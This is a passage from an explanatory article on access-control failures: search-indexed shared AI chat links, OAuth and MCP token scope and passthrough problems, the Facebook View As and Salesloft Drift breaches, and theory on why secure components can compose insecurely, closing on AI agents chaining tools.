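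OpenAI still bears responsibility even if users misunderstood the checkbox. Willison points out that to understand it, a user needed to know how a secret address works, what a search index is and that a website can control whether its pages appear in one. Most people who share a chat have no reason to want it on Google, so they could easily assume the box meant something else. Clearer wording might not have prevented the mistake. Meta's AI app had a "Post to feed" button that was, at least by August 2025, plainly labelled as making the result visible to anyone, yet people had published intimate conversations with it by mistake.

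Later that August, a larger case involved no opt-in. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 chats with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Pressing "share" created a link, which Grok published on its website and left open to search engines without warning the user. It is hard to say users misunderstood the dialog, because it didn't tell them that sharing a chat with a friend also published it.

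Shared chats from Anthropic's chatbot Claude have also appeared in search results. In 2025, Anthropic told Forbes that it blocked search engines from crawling shared chats and that the ones in search results were there because users had posted the links online, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. In July 2026, shared Claude chats appeared on Google again, and Nolan reports that some contained home addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

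This time two protections may have interfered with each other. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask search engines not to fetch certain pages, or it can put a "noindex" instruction on a page to keep that page out of search results. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found both in use on shared Claude chats on 27 July. But a search engine has to fetch a page to read its noindex instruction, as Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* explains. When another site links to the page, the combinations work out as follows:

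| robots.txt blocks the page | Page has noindex | What Google can do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Read the page and list it |
| No | Yes | Read the instruction and leave the page out |
| Yes | No | List the address without reading the page |
| Yes | Yes | List the address, because it cannot see the instruction |

Adding the block disables the noindex instruction because Google can no longer see it. Google's listing then contains only the address, but a stranger can open the chat with that alone. Search Engine Journal could not establish which settings were in place when Google first found the links, so this conflict is a plausible but unproven cause. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that search engines find these links only after someone posts them publicly. A public post would reveal the address to Google, and the block would then prevent Google from seeing the noindex instruction.

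Claude's dialog accurately described access as open to "anyone with the link", but TechSpot notes that it gave no clear warning about search engines. In *Public links for shared chats*, Anthropic now advises users to treat a public link as public.

### Expiry, revocation and sign-in

Some leaks have specific remedies. Tennison advises against link shorteners that make an address easier to guess, and suggests putting the secret after a "#" in the address, a part that browsers leave out of referrer headers, although scripts on the page can still read it. Three broader remedies limit what a leaked link can do, whichever way it leaked:

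| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A limit on how long a leak matters, even if nobody notices it | Invited readers lose access too, and need a new link |
| Revocation | The owner's power to end access after a leak | Everyone who shares the link loses access, unless each person has their own |
| Sign-in | The server's check on who is reading | Readers need accounts, and they can no longer bring in others by forwarding the link |

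Expiry works well for links that people need only briefly. Uber fixed its problem by making links expire after 48 hours. A password-reset link may last 15 minutes, though Tennison warns that a determined attacker could still intercept and use it in that time. Many services set no time limit. Danish and colleagues opened their links at least a year after the texts arrived, and about 46 per cent of the links that exposed personal data were more than two years old. ChatGPT users cannot set expiry dates on their shared links.

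Revoking a link works only if the owner learns of the leak and knows where to turn the link off. When the Claude chats disappeared from Google's results in July 2026, many of the links still worked for anyone who already had them, according to Nolan. Turning off a Claude link disables it immediately, but it doesn't delete copies other people have made, and a search engine may keep listing the link for a while. Locking a chat in ChatGPT doesn't disable its shared link, though an owner might assume it does. Tennison suggests a separate link for each recipient, which lets the owner revoke one person's access without affecting the others, but the owner has to keep track of who received which link.

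If a service requires sign-in, having the link is no longer enough to open a chat, because the server also checks the reader against a list of people. On Anthropic's business plans, only members of the organization can open a shared chat, along with outsiders invited by email if an administrator allows it. OpenAI limits links from business workspaces to members of the same workspace. These links are stricter about who can read the chat, but they can also show messages that the owner adds after sharing, whereas a link from a personal account shows a fixed snapshot.

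The check also has to be hard to pass by guessing. Five of the services that Danish and colleagues studied asked for something like a date of birth or a postcode before showing the most sensitive records. Four of those five had answers that were easy to guess and did not block repeated attempts.

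## How do delegated tokens come to carry more power than anyone meant to give?

A shared link usually opens one document, but the token that connects an app to someone's account may give access to everything in it. People create such tokens whenever they click "Allow" to connect a calendar, a mailbox or an AI agent to another service. Most of these connections use OAuth, which lets the owner limit what the app receives. But the limits work only if the right server checks them, and a token can gain permissions through bugs or a series of small approvals without anyone deciding how much access it should have in total.

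### What an OAuth grant contains

Suppose Alice wants an assistant app to read the files she keeps on a file server. MCP uses OAuth for connections over the web, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange, which in outline runs like this:

1. The app asks for a file without a token. The file server refuses, and its reply names the permission required, such as "files:read", and where to find the authorization server.
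2. The app opens Alice's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the app's identifier, the permissions it wants and the address of the file server.
3. Alice signs in and approves.
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the app's registered address with a temporary code.
5. The app exchanges the code for an access token. It also sends a secret value showing that it started the request, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.
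6. The app attaches the token to every request, and the file server checks the token before answering.

The token stands for a grant with five parts:

| Part | In Alice's case | What the file server has to check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Alice | Alice may open the file |
| Client | The assistant app | The request comes from the assistant |
| Scope | "files:read" | The request is a read |
| Audience | The file server | The token is meant for this server |
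| Expiry | One hour | The hour has not passed |

The limits on a bearer token have no effect until the server compares them with the request. Some tokens contain the limits, with a signature that stops the holder from altering them, and others are random strings that the server uses to look the limits up. The hardest limit to check is which client may use the token, because a thief who copies the token can send exactly what the assistant would send.

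Scopes can also be too broad from the start, since an app cannot ask for less than the smallest scope a service offers. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave the server blanket access to act for them in public and private projects, when a task might have involved only one.

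An app that starts with a narrow scope may gain broader access later. If Alice's assistant has "files:read" and tries to change a file, the server replies that it needs "files:write". The specification advises the app to request a new token with the union of the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. Each such request can add scopes but never removes any. Alice may have had a good reason for each approval and still never have considered whether one app should hold all of those scopes.

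When a server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the app requests every scope the server lists as supported. This is harmless if the list contains only basic permissions, as the specification intends. But the Model Context Protocol's developer guidance, *Security Best Practices*, describes publishing every possible scope in that list as a common mistake.

A token's expiry time can also understate how long an app will have access. Many apps receive a second credential, a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The app holding Alice's one-hour token may therefore keep its access until somebody revokes it.

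### Three bugs in Facebook's "View As"

Facebook's "View As" feature let people check their privacy settings by viewing their own profile as a particular friend would see it. On 28 September 2018, Facebook announced that attackers had used the feature to steal access tokens, which keep people logged in without a password (Rosen, 2018, *Security Update*). In technical details added the same day, Pedro Canahuati, Facebook's engineering vice-president, attributed the theft to three bugs. He did not say what each bug would have done alone, but we can infer this fairly confidently from his description.

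The first bug was that the View As page, which was supposed to be view-only, still showed the box friends use to post birthday greetings, and this box included an option to upload a video. On its own, the bug would not have given anyone access to an account.

The second was in a new video uploader that Facebook introduced in July 2017. The uploader wrongly generated an access token with the permissions of Facebook's mobile app. On an ordinary page, the token would have been for the person using the uploader, who was already logged in to that account. It would have been a needlessly powerful credential to leave in a web page, but it would have given that person no new access.

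The third bug was that, inside View As, the uploader generated the token for the person being looked up instead of the viewer. This depended on the first bug, which made the uploader appear there when it should not have, and on the second, which made it generate a token at all.

Together, the three bugs let users log in as any friend they could look up. If Alice viewed her profile as Bob, the page loaded the greeting box, the box loaded the uploader, and the uploader put a token for Bob's account into the page's code, where Alice could find it. Fixing any one of the bugs would have prevented this.

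Facebook didn't explain why the uploader issued a credential for the wrong person. One plausible reason is that View As has to build the page as though Bob were looking at it, so any code that looks up the current user finds Bob. That is correct for deciding which photos to show but wrong for issuing a credential. Call forwarding caused similar trouble for call screening, but both of those features worked correctly, whereas Facebook described all three of its faults as bugs. Even so, a tester who found only one of the bugs could reasonably have given it a low priority.

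The flaw existed for 14 months before Facebook noticed an unusual spike in activity that began on 14 September 2018. On 25 September, engineers determined that the spike was an attack, and they fixed the flaw within two days. According to *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018), the attackers started with accounts they controlled and stole tokens for those accounts' friends, then for friends of friends, until they had reached about 400,000 people. They then used some of these people's friend lists to steal tokens for about 30 million people.

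Facebook's figures changed as the investigation went on, and they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Almost 50 million | Accounts that Facebook first believed were affected |
| About 90 million | Accounts whose tokens Facebook reset, which were the first group plus 40 million that someone had looked up with View As in the past year |
| About 30 million | Accounts whose tokens the attackers actually stole, according to the later count |

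The attackers took names and contact details from 15 million of the 30 million people. They took the same from another 14 million, along with details such as religion, birth date, recent searches and the last ten places where the person had checked in. They took nothing from the remaining million. Resetting the tokens made the stolen ones useless, so nobody had to change a password. Facebook also turned off View As. In May 2019 it restored only the version that shows how a profile looks to people who are not friends, which the bugs had not affected.

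In December 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, a total of €251 million over the token breach. The Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* attributes €110 million of this to a failure of data protection by default, because the tokens gave "unnecessarily broad access" for their purpose. Another €130 million was for inadequate protection in the system's design, and the rest was for poor reporting and record-keeping after the breach.

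### Salesloft Drift and its customers' data

In August 2025, thieves did serious damage with OAuth tokens that customers had granted on purpose, unlike the tokens that Facebook's uploader should never have issued. Many businesses had connected Drift, a website chatbot sold by Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Each connection gave Drift a token, so Drift held tokens for a large number of companies in one place.

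Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes the findings of the security firm Mandiant's investigation. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded material. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the resulting thefts from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The Google researchers found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, which had received valid tokens and returned data that those tokens covered.

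Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the customers. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days studying how the data was organized, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Some of its own customers had included passwords or keys in support messages, although Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted to collect such credentials, so a stolen token for one service could give access to several more.

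Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Three days later, Cloudflare learned that it was affected. Cloudflare says hundreds of organizations were affected, and CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number at up to 700.

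Cloudflare's own infrastructure was intact, but its support records were only as safe as Salesloft's GitHub account. An access table would have listed Drift as one subject with the right to read certain records, without showing who could break into Drift or how many other companies' tokens made it a worthwhile target.

A narrower grant or a check on where requests came from could have reduced the damage. The intruder also stole tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those narrower tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruder could not use them to reach other accounts in the same companies. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses, and Cloudflare now recommends restricting connected apps to such addresses.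 A stolen token would then fail when used from elsewhere, though an intruder still inside Drift's systems could have sent requests from there.

### Consent that carries over to another app

Connecting an AI agent often adds another intermediary. An MCP server may be a proxy, which means that agent apps connect to it and it connects to a third-party service on their behalf. Such a proxy can become a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler did, and the Model Context Protocol guidance lists four conditions that together make this possible:

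- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the third-party service, whichever app it is working for.
- Apps can register themselves with the proxy, and each receives its own identifier.
- After the user's first approval, the third-party service stores a cookie in the user's browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each app.

The first three have ordinary uses. A fixed identifier may be the only kind the third-party service accepts, self-registration lets new apps connect without paperwork, and the cookie saves people from answering the same question repeatedly. But suppose Alice approves the proxy while setting up an assistant she trusts. The third-party service sets a cookie recording that she approved the proxy, the only client it can see. If a malicious app later registers with the proxy and Alice follows a link from its maker, the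 service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy then completes the grant for the malicious app, which can use Alice's account through the proxy even though she only meant to approve the assistant.

The remedy is to get the user's consent for each client separately. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) is part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, which was still the latest release in late November. It requires a proxy with a fixed identifier to get the user's consent for each self-registered app before forwarding the user to the third-party service. The proxy must record which apps each user has approved. Its consent page must show the app's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the result, which must exactly match the one the app registered. A cookie that records consent must name the app, because the problem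 arose from records that showed a user had agreed but not which app they had approved.

The July version also deprecates the older method of self-registration, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026). Servers may keep that method for compatibility, and the attack still applies to proxies that do. In the preferred replacement, an app's identifier is a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the app. This proves that the app's maker controls the web domain, but not which program on Alice's computer is waiting to receive the code, so a malicious local program can still present itself under a trusted app's name. Authorization servers must therefore show where the code will go, and the specification recommends an extra warning when it will go only to the user's own machine.

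### Token passthrough

The guidance also forbids "token passthrough", in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was meant for that server and forwards it to another service. Although the server adds no authority of its own, the service that receives the token may treat it as coming from the MCP server, or assume that the MCP server has already checked it. The receiving service's logs may then attribute the request to the wrong party. And if several services accept the same token, an intruder who gets into one of them can use the token at the others.

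Suppose Alice's assistant connects to a notes server that turns out to be malicious. The assistant sends it a token, as it would to any server. If her file server also accepts that token, the operator of the notes server can use it to read her files. An audience check prevents this because the file server rejects tokens issued for other servers.

The check works only if the app, the authorization server and the server receiving the token all cooperate. Since June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) has required apps to name the intended server when they request a token. MCP servers must reject tokens meant for anyone else, and an MCP server that needs data from another service must get a separate token from that service's authorization server. The check is weakest at the authorization server, which may not support audiences. The app must still name the intended server in that case, but the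 MCP server needs some other way to confirm that the token is meant for it.

Separate tokens stop passthrough, but they also give the MCP server authority of its own, so it could become a confused deputy. A proxy therefore needs both remedies. An audience check alone would not have protected Alice from the malicious app in the previous example, because the token that app received was properly issued for the proxy.

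These rules also apply only where developers use them. The NSA pointed out in May 2026 that authorization is optional in MCP, and that the version then in force did not require tokens to expire or be rotated. Authorization is still optional in the July version, which recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them.

### Narrowing rights along a chain

A program that delegates part of its work can also delegate only part of its authority. Suppose Alice's assistant uses a research tool, which in turn uses a translation tool:

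| Delegation | Restriction added | Rights that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to the assistant | Project folder only | Read and change files in the project folder |
| Assistant to research tool | Reading only | Read files in the project folder |
| Research tool to translation tool | One report, until 10:05 | Read that report until 10:05 |

If R₀ is everything Alice may do and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rights in the three rows, then R₃ ⊆ R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀. The translation tool cannot change the report or open another file, even if an attacker takes it over completely.

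Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let each holder add a restriction without contacting the server. They rely on a keyed one-way function H and a secret key K that only the file server knows. The server starts with a signature t₀ = H(K, identifier), and each restriction produces a new signature from the last:

- t₁ = H(t₀, "project folder only")
- t₂ = H(t₁, "reading only")
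- t₃ = H(t₂, "this report, until 10:05")

The translation tool receives the identifier, the three restrictions and t₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When it requests the report, the file server recomputes the sequence from K, compares the result with t₃ and checks that the request satisfies every restriction. To remove "reading only", the tool would need t₁, which it cannot compute from t₃. The same one-way property stops a new member of a group chat from computing earlier chain keys. But adding a restriction is optional, so if the assistant forwards its macaroon unchanged, the research tool can change files too.

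Token exchange, an OAuth extension standardized in 2020, puts the authorization server in charge of each delegation. The research tool submits its own token and requests a new one for the translation tool. The new token can have a different audience, which suits an MCP server that has to call another service, and it can record who is acting for whom. Each delegation requires an extra request. The standard also leaves the new token's permissions up to the authorization server's policy, so the new token carries fewer rights only if that policy reduces them.

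Neither method prevents misuse of the rights that remain. Like Bob with the payroll file, the translation tool can still pass on whatever it is allowed to read. If Drift's token for Cloudflare had covered only support cases, the thief could still have taken everything Cloudflare lost, because all of it was text from support cases.

Rights shrink along a single chain of delegation, but a program at the end of several chains holds all of their rights at once. The translation tool might have Alice's permission to read one report and its operator's permission to post on a public website. Both grants are narrow, but together they let the tool publish the report, even if the servers check each one perfectly. Preventing this would require a limit attached to the report's contents rather than to the program that reads them.

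## Why can parts that are each secure form an insecure whole?

Two programs that each reveal nothing about a secret can reveal it together. Suppose the secret is a single bit, s, such as Alice's yes-or-no vote. One program chooses a key bit, k, by tossing a fair coin, and publishes it. The other publishes c = s ⊕ k, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

| Secret s | Key k | Published c = s ⊕ k |
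|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If an outsider sees only c = 1, the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The key alone also reveals nothing, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the vote. But anyone who sees both can recover the secret by computing c ⊕ k = s.

The second program's guarantee depends on the key staying private, but the first program publishes it. An engineer who wrote that assumption down could have caught the mistake. Theorists in the 1980s found harder cases, in which two machines are connected correctly but the combination still leaks secrets. Explaining these cases requires a more precise definition of secrecy.

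### Promises about one run and about many

A trace is the sequence of actions recorded in one run of a system. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set T of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, meaning that every trace is acceptable by itself.

A safety property is a trace property that rules out a bad event. The event must happen at a definite point in the run, and nothing later can undo it. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a safety property. Access control is also a safety property, where the bad event is an operation the requester had no right to perform. When Bob copies a salary into the notice file and Carol reads it, no such event occurs, so the run satisfies access control.

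Noninterference is the property that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes. Goguen and Meseguer defined it for deterministic systems, whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Clarkson and Schneider's formula for it compares two runs, t and t′:

∀t ∈ T, ∃t′ ∈ T: secret-inputs(t′) = none and public-events(t′) = public-events(t)

For every run t, there must be another run t′ that looks the same to the outsider but has no secret inputs. We can't check this by looking at t alone, because it depends on whether t′ exists. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A limit on average response time is another example, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

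Systems that make unpredictable choices need a different version of noninterference. Generalized noninterference requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂, there is a third run t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. Whatever an outsider sees is then compatible with any secret inputs the system can receive. This definition covers only which runs are possible, not how probable they are, so even in a system that satisfies it, what the outsider sees can make some secrets much more likely than others.

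### Why the theorems about safety don't carry over

Good theorems exist for combining trace properties, which are sets of acceptable traces. With one by Abadi and Lamport, an engineer can work out whether a combined system meets its specification from the specifications of its components, including what each component assumes about its surroundings. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) shows that such theorems cannot apply directly to secrecy, because secrecy is not a trace property. A system that can produce every possible trace satisfies secrecy, because every public history can occur with every secret one. If secrecy were a trace property, its set would therefore have to contain all traces, and every system would satisfy it, even one that copies each secret input to a public output.

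The underlying difference is that removing some of a program's possible runs never breaks a trace property but can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h. Both outputs are possible whatever h is, so the outsider can't rule out either value of h. If a programmer removes the options to output 0 and 1, the program always outputs h.

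Connecting two programs also removes some of their possible runs. A run of one program can be paired with a run of the other only if each program receives every message the other sends. If both programs satisfy a safety property in every run, they still satisfy it in the runs that remain. But secrecy may fail, because it requires other possible runs that look the same to an observer but contain a different secret, and the connection may have removed those runs.

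Some hyperproperties are fairly easy to check. One version of noninterference requires that if two runs look alike to the outsider at the start, they continue to look alike. A single pair of runs can show that a system violates this requirement, so an engineer can run two copies of the system side by side and check a safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method works whenever some fixed number of runs is enough to show a violation. It doesn't work for generalized noninterference, because a run that seems to be missing may be one the tester has not yet seen.

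### McCullough's counting machines

Daryl McCullough found two machines that each keep their secret inputs hidden but fail to do so when connected. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report that McCullough co-wrote, set out the example. Machine A works like this:

1. It receives any number of secret inputs and sends any number of secret outputs.
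2. At some point it sends the public message "stop".
3. It then publishes "odd" or "even", according to the total number of secret inputs and outputs before "stop".

An outsider who reads "odd" learns nothing about the inputs, because the machine could have sent one more or one fewer secret output. Machine B is the same except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

When the two machines are connected, A's secret outputs become secret inputs to B, B's secret outputs become secret inputs to A, and A's "stop" goes to B. Messages arrive instantly, so both machines stop counting at the same moment. If A sends x secret messages to B, B sends y to A, and s secret inputs reach A from outside, then A counts x + y + s and B counts x + y.

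| Outside inputs s | Messages between machines x + y | A publishes | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | even | even |
| 0 | 3 | odd | odd |
| 1 | 2 | odd | even |
| 1 | 3 | even | odd |

If the reports differ, the outsider knows that at least one secret input arrived. This is the XOR table again, with the parity of x + y as the key. The key hides s in A's report, but B's report reveals the key. This time, though, everything is labelled correctly. Secret outputs go only to secret inputs, and B's report is harmless when B runs alone.

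The leak depends on the line from B back to A. If B's secret outputs went somewhere else, A would count x + s and B would count x + y. The outsider cannot see y, which may be odd or even, so any pair of reports would fit any number of secret inputs. Sending B's secret outputs back to A puts y into both totals, so it cancels out.

The outsider learns only one bit, but Brackin and colleagues warn that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

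### Restrictiveness

McCullough's remedy was a stricter property, called restrictiveness, that does survive connection. It looks at a machine's internal state as well as its outputs. Two states are equivalent if they differ only in secret information. As Brackin and colleagues define it, a machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

- It accepts every input in every state.
- If it is in either of two equivalent states and receives inputs that differ only in their secret part, it can reach equivalent states again.
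- Whatever it can output from one state, it can match from an equivalent state with outputs that look the same to an outsider, and the resulting states are also equivalent.

So a secret input may not change the public part of the state at all. Machine B breaks this rule because the parity of its count determines what it will publish, and every secret input flips that parity. When B runs alone, another secret output can flip it back, unless "stop" arrives immediately after the input. A machine that ignored its count and chose "odd" or "even" at random after "stop" would be restrictive.

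*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness as a property that connected systems keep if each part has it. The proof works one message at a time. Suppose two states of the combined system are equivalent in both machines, A and B, and A sends B a message from the first state. The third condition ensures that A can send something that looks the same from the other state. The second condition ensures that B's states remain equivalent after the message arrives. The combined system is therefore back in equivalent states, and the same argument applies to the next message.

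A program that receives nothing above its own security level and sends nothing below it is automatically restrictive, even if its author was malicious. So engineers need to prove restrictiveness only for the components that handle both secret and public data, such as a file server.

But restrictiveness rejects machines like B that are secure by themselves and might never be part of a loop. It also applies only to machines that accept every input. This excludes a mailbox that refuses messages when full, because the sender learns something about its contents from a refusal. Brackin and colleagues say that restrictiveness doesn't apply to such systems, but that they may still be secure. They also found the property awkward for shared resources, because an engineer has to model a shared file as an extra process that manages it, then show that this process is secure and always replies. They developed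 two variants to deal with this.

### Why feedback matters

McLean asked which kinds of connection cause the trouble. In a product, two systems run side by side and exchange nothing. In a cascade, the first system's output becomes the second's input. In feedback, each system's output also affects the other's input. If both parts have one of the following properties, the results are:

| Property | What it requires | Product or cascade | Feedback |
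|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any secret history can occur with any public history | Preserved | Preserved |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret events from a run leaves a possible run | Preserved | Preserved |
| Generalized noninterference | Any secret inputs can occur with any public history | Preserved | Can fail |
| Generalized noninference | Any public history can occur with no secret inputs | Preserved | Can fail |

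All four require certain combined runs to exist, and feedback makes such runs hard to find. In a cascade, the second system only has to accept what the first one sends. With feedback, the first system's run must also be able to accept the second system's reply, and so on at every step. McLean shows that for any time i, there may be a pair of runs that fit together up to i. But secrecy requires a single pair that fits together at every time, and there may be none.

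Another of McCullough's examples lets McLean measure how much feedback can leak. Each of two machines processes secret requests. When a public "cancel" message arrives, an idle machine publishes "nothing to cancel" half the time, and a busy machine never does. If a machine running alone is fast enough, it is always idle when "cancel" arrives, so its public output reveals nothing. But if each machine passes its finished requests to the other, a request goes round the loop indefinitely and one machine is always busy. The chances of each public result are then:

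| | Neither says "nothing to cancel" | Only the first does | Only the second does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret requests | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Requests in the loop | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

A malicious program with access to secrets can therefore signal to an outsider by submitting or blocking requests. McLean puts the channel's capacity at about 0.17 bits per use, although each machine alone leaks nothing.

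Two later papers support McLean's diagnosis. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection when there is no feedback, and showed how to connect systems with feedback while preserving noninterference. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) proved that feedback between two components is the only kind of connection that can break generalized noninterference, and stated exactly when it does.

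The XOR programs have no feedback, but they don't contradict these theorems, which assume that each part is secure with its inputs labelled correctly. Once the key is public, the program that publishes s ⊕ k is insecure by itself, because its output changes with the secret while the key stays the same.

Separability is simpler than restrictiveness and is preserved by all three kinds of connection, but it doesn't allow public events to affect secret ones. It therefore rules out systems that keep a secret log of public activity, even though outsiders learn nothing from the log. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) proposes a weaker condition, the "perfect security property", which allows such a log, and proves that connection preserves it. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) unifies many of these results and finds that combining components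 can also make a system secure. For example, a system whose secret and public components have no link to each other satisfies most of these properties without a separate proof for each component.

The same problem can arise with existing tools. Jif, JSFlow and several other tools check programs for leaks of secrets using a version of noninterference that ignores what an outsider might learn from whether a program keeps making progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs that each meet this condition can form an insecure system when they run in parallel and each gets its fair share of turns.

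### Can anyone tell whether a right will leak?

Even apart from information flow, it can be hard to tell who may eventually gain a right, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer such questions for every access-control system.

They model a system as an access table and a fixed list of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One command might be "if Alice owns the file, enter 'read' in Bob's cell". A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that didn't already have it. They call the question of whether a right can leak "safety", but this is different from a safety property. Not every leak is bad, since sharing a file also counts as one. To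 make the question useful, they suggest first removing the people the owner trusts from the table, then asking whether anyone else could spread the right.

The proof shows that an access table can act as a computer. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues translate the machine into permissions:

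- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject holds over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject for the cell it is reading.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for these rights and replaces them. If the machine moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

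The right that stands for the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

For some restricted systems the question can be answered:

| Restriction | How hard the question is |
|---|---|
| Each command makes only one change | Decidable, and fast for any given system, but probably slow in general if the commands vary too |
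| No command creates subjects or objects | Decidable, but probably takes exponential time in the worst case |
| One particular system, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) | Decidable in time proportional to the system's size |
| "Acyclic attenuating" schemes | Decidable |

The first restriction works because a command that creates a file cannot also give anyone rights to it. New objects all start out blank, so they cannot form a tape. But the restriction is too strict for practical use. In the paper's model of Unix, the command that creates a file also makes the user its owner, which is two changes. Tripunitara and Li (2013), in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a faulty assumption in the 1976 argument about how hard this case is.

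The linear-time result appears in *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*. The last row comes from Ravi Sandhu, whose 1988 paper on these schemes is on the reading list *The safety problem in access control*. In these schemes, roughly, a new subject gets no more rights than its creator, and subject types cannot create one another in a cycle.

Harrison and colleagues caution that their theorem rules out only a single method for deciding whether any given system is safe. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Real computers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, though answering it could take far too long in practice.

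### Which earlier failures do the theorems explain?

Most of the failures in group chats, shared links and tokens were simpler than McCullough's example. A useful test is whether you could see the failure in a single complete record of what happened.

| Earlier case | Does one run show the failure? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bob copies a salary into the notice file | Not in general | Access control holds but noninterference fails |
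| A translation tool may read a private report and post publicly | Not in general | The same |
| Forwarding connects a call to a blocked number | Yes | Screening assumed that the call would end at the dialled number |
| Hardy's compiler overwrites the billing file | Yes | The compiler used its own right on a user's behalf |
| A removed reader opens a new document | Yes | The check used an out-of-date list |
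| Facebook's "View As" issues a token for the wrong person | Yes | Three ordinary bugs |

One run can't show that Bob copied the salary, because the number in the notice file might have come from somewhere else. The test is to change the salary in the payroll file and see whether the notice changes too. The translation tool raises the same problem, since it might post a summary that shares no words with the report. In both cases the theory explains why perfect access checks don't help. But neither case involves feedback, and Bob's ability to copy from one file to the other is insecure by itself under noninterference, though it looks secure under access control, which is a weaker requirement.

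The blocked call violates a safety property, so the older theorems about combining components apply. To use them, an engineer would have to prove that every call ends at the number the caller dialled, and the proof would fail once someone added call forwarding. But the method works only if someone has written that assumption down.

The 1976 model can describe the compiler case. Harrison and colleagues represent indirect access, in which one subject reads a file through another, as a right that briefly appears in the first subject's cell. Modelled this way, Hardy's user briefly gains the right to write to the billing file, which counts as a leak. Tymshare's staff could have found this leak by following the few steps involved, without a general algorithm. Finding who can add readers to a WhatsApp group also takes only a few steps. Undecidability matters only in systems with much richer rules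 for creating subjects and passing on rights.

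## What changes when an AI agent combines the features?

A telephone switch runs its features in an order that engineers fixed in advance, so they can at least list the possible orders and check each one. When a user asks an AI agent for a result, the model decides as it works which tools to call and what to pass from one to the next. With 32 tools, there are 32,768 possible sequences of three calls, and the same request may produce different sequences on different days.

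The translation tool in the earlier example could publish a private report by combining two narrow permissions. A combination can also break a company's rules even when no data leaves the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database tool that passes confidential records to a planning tool approved only for less sensitive material. The planning tool then handles the records without the controls they require.

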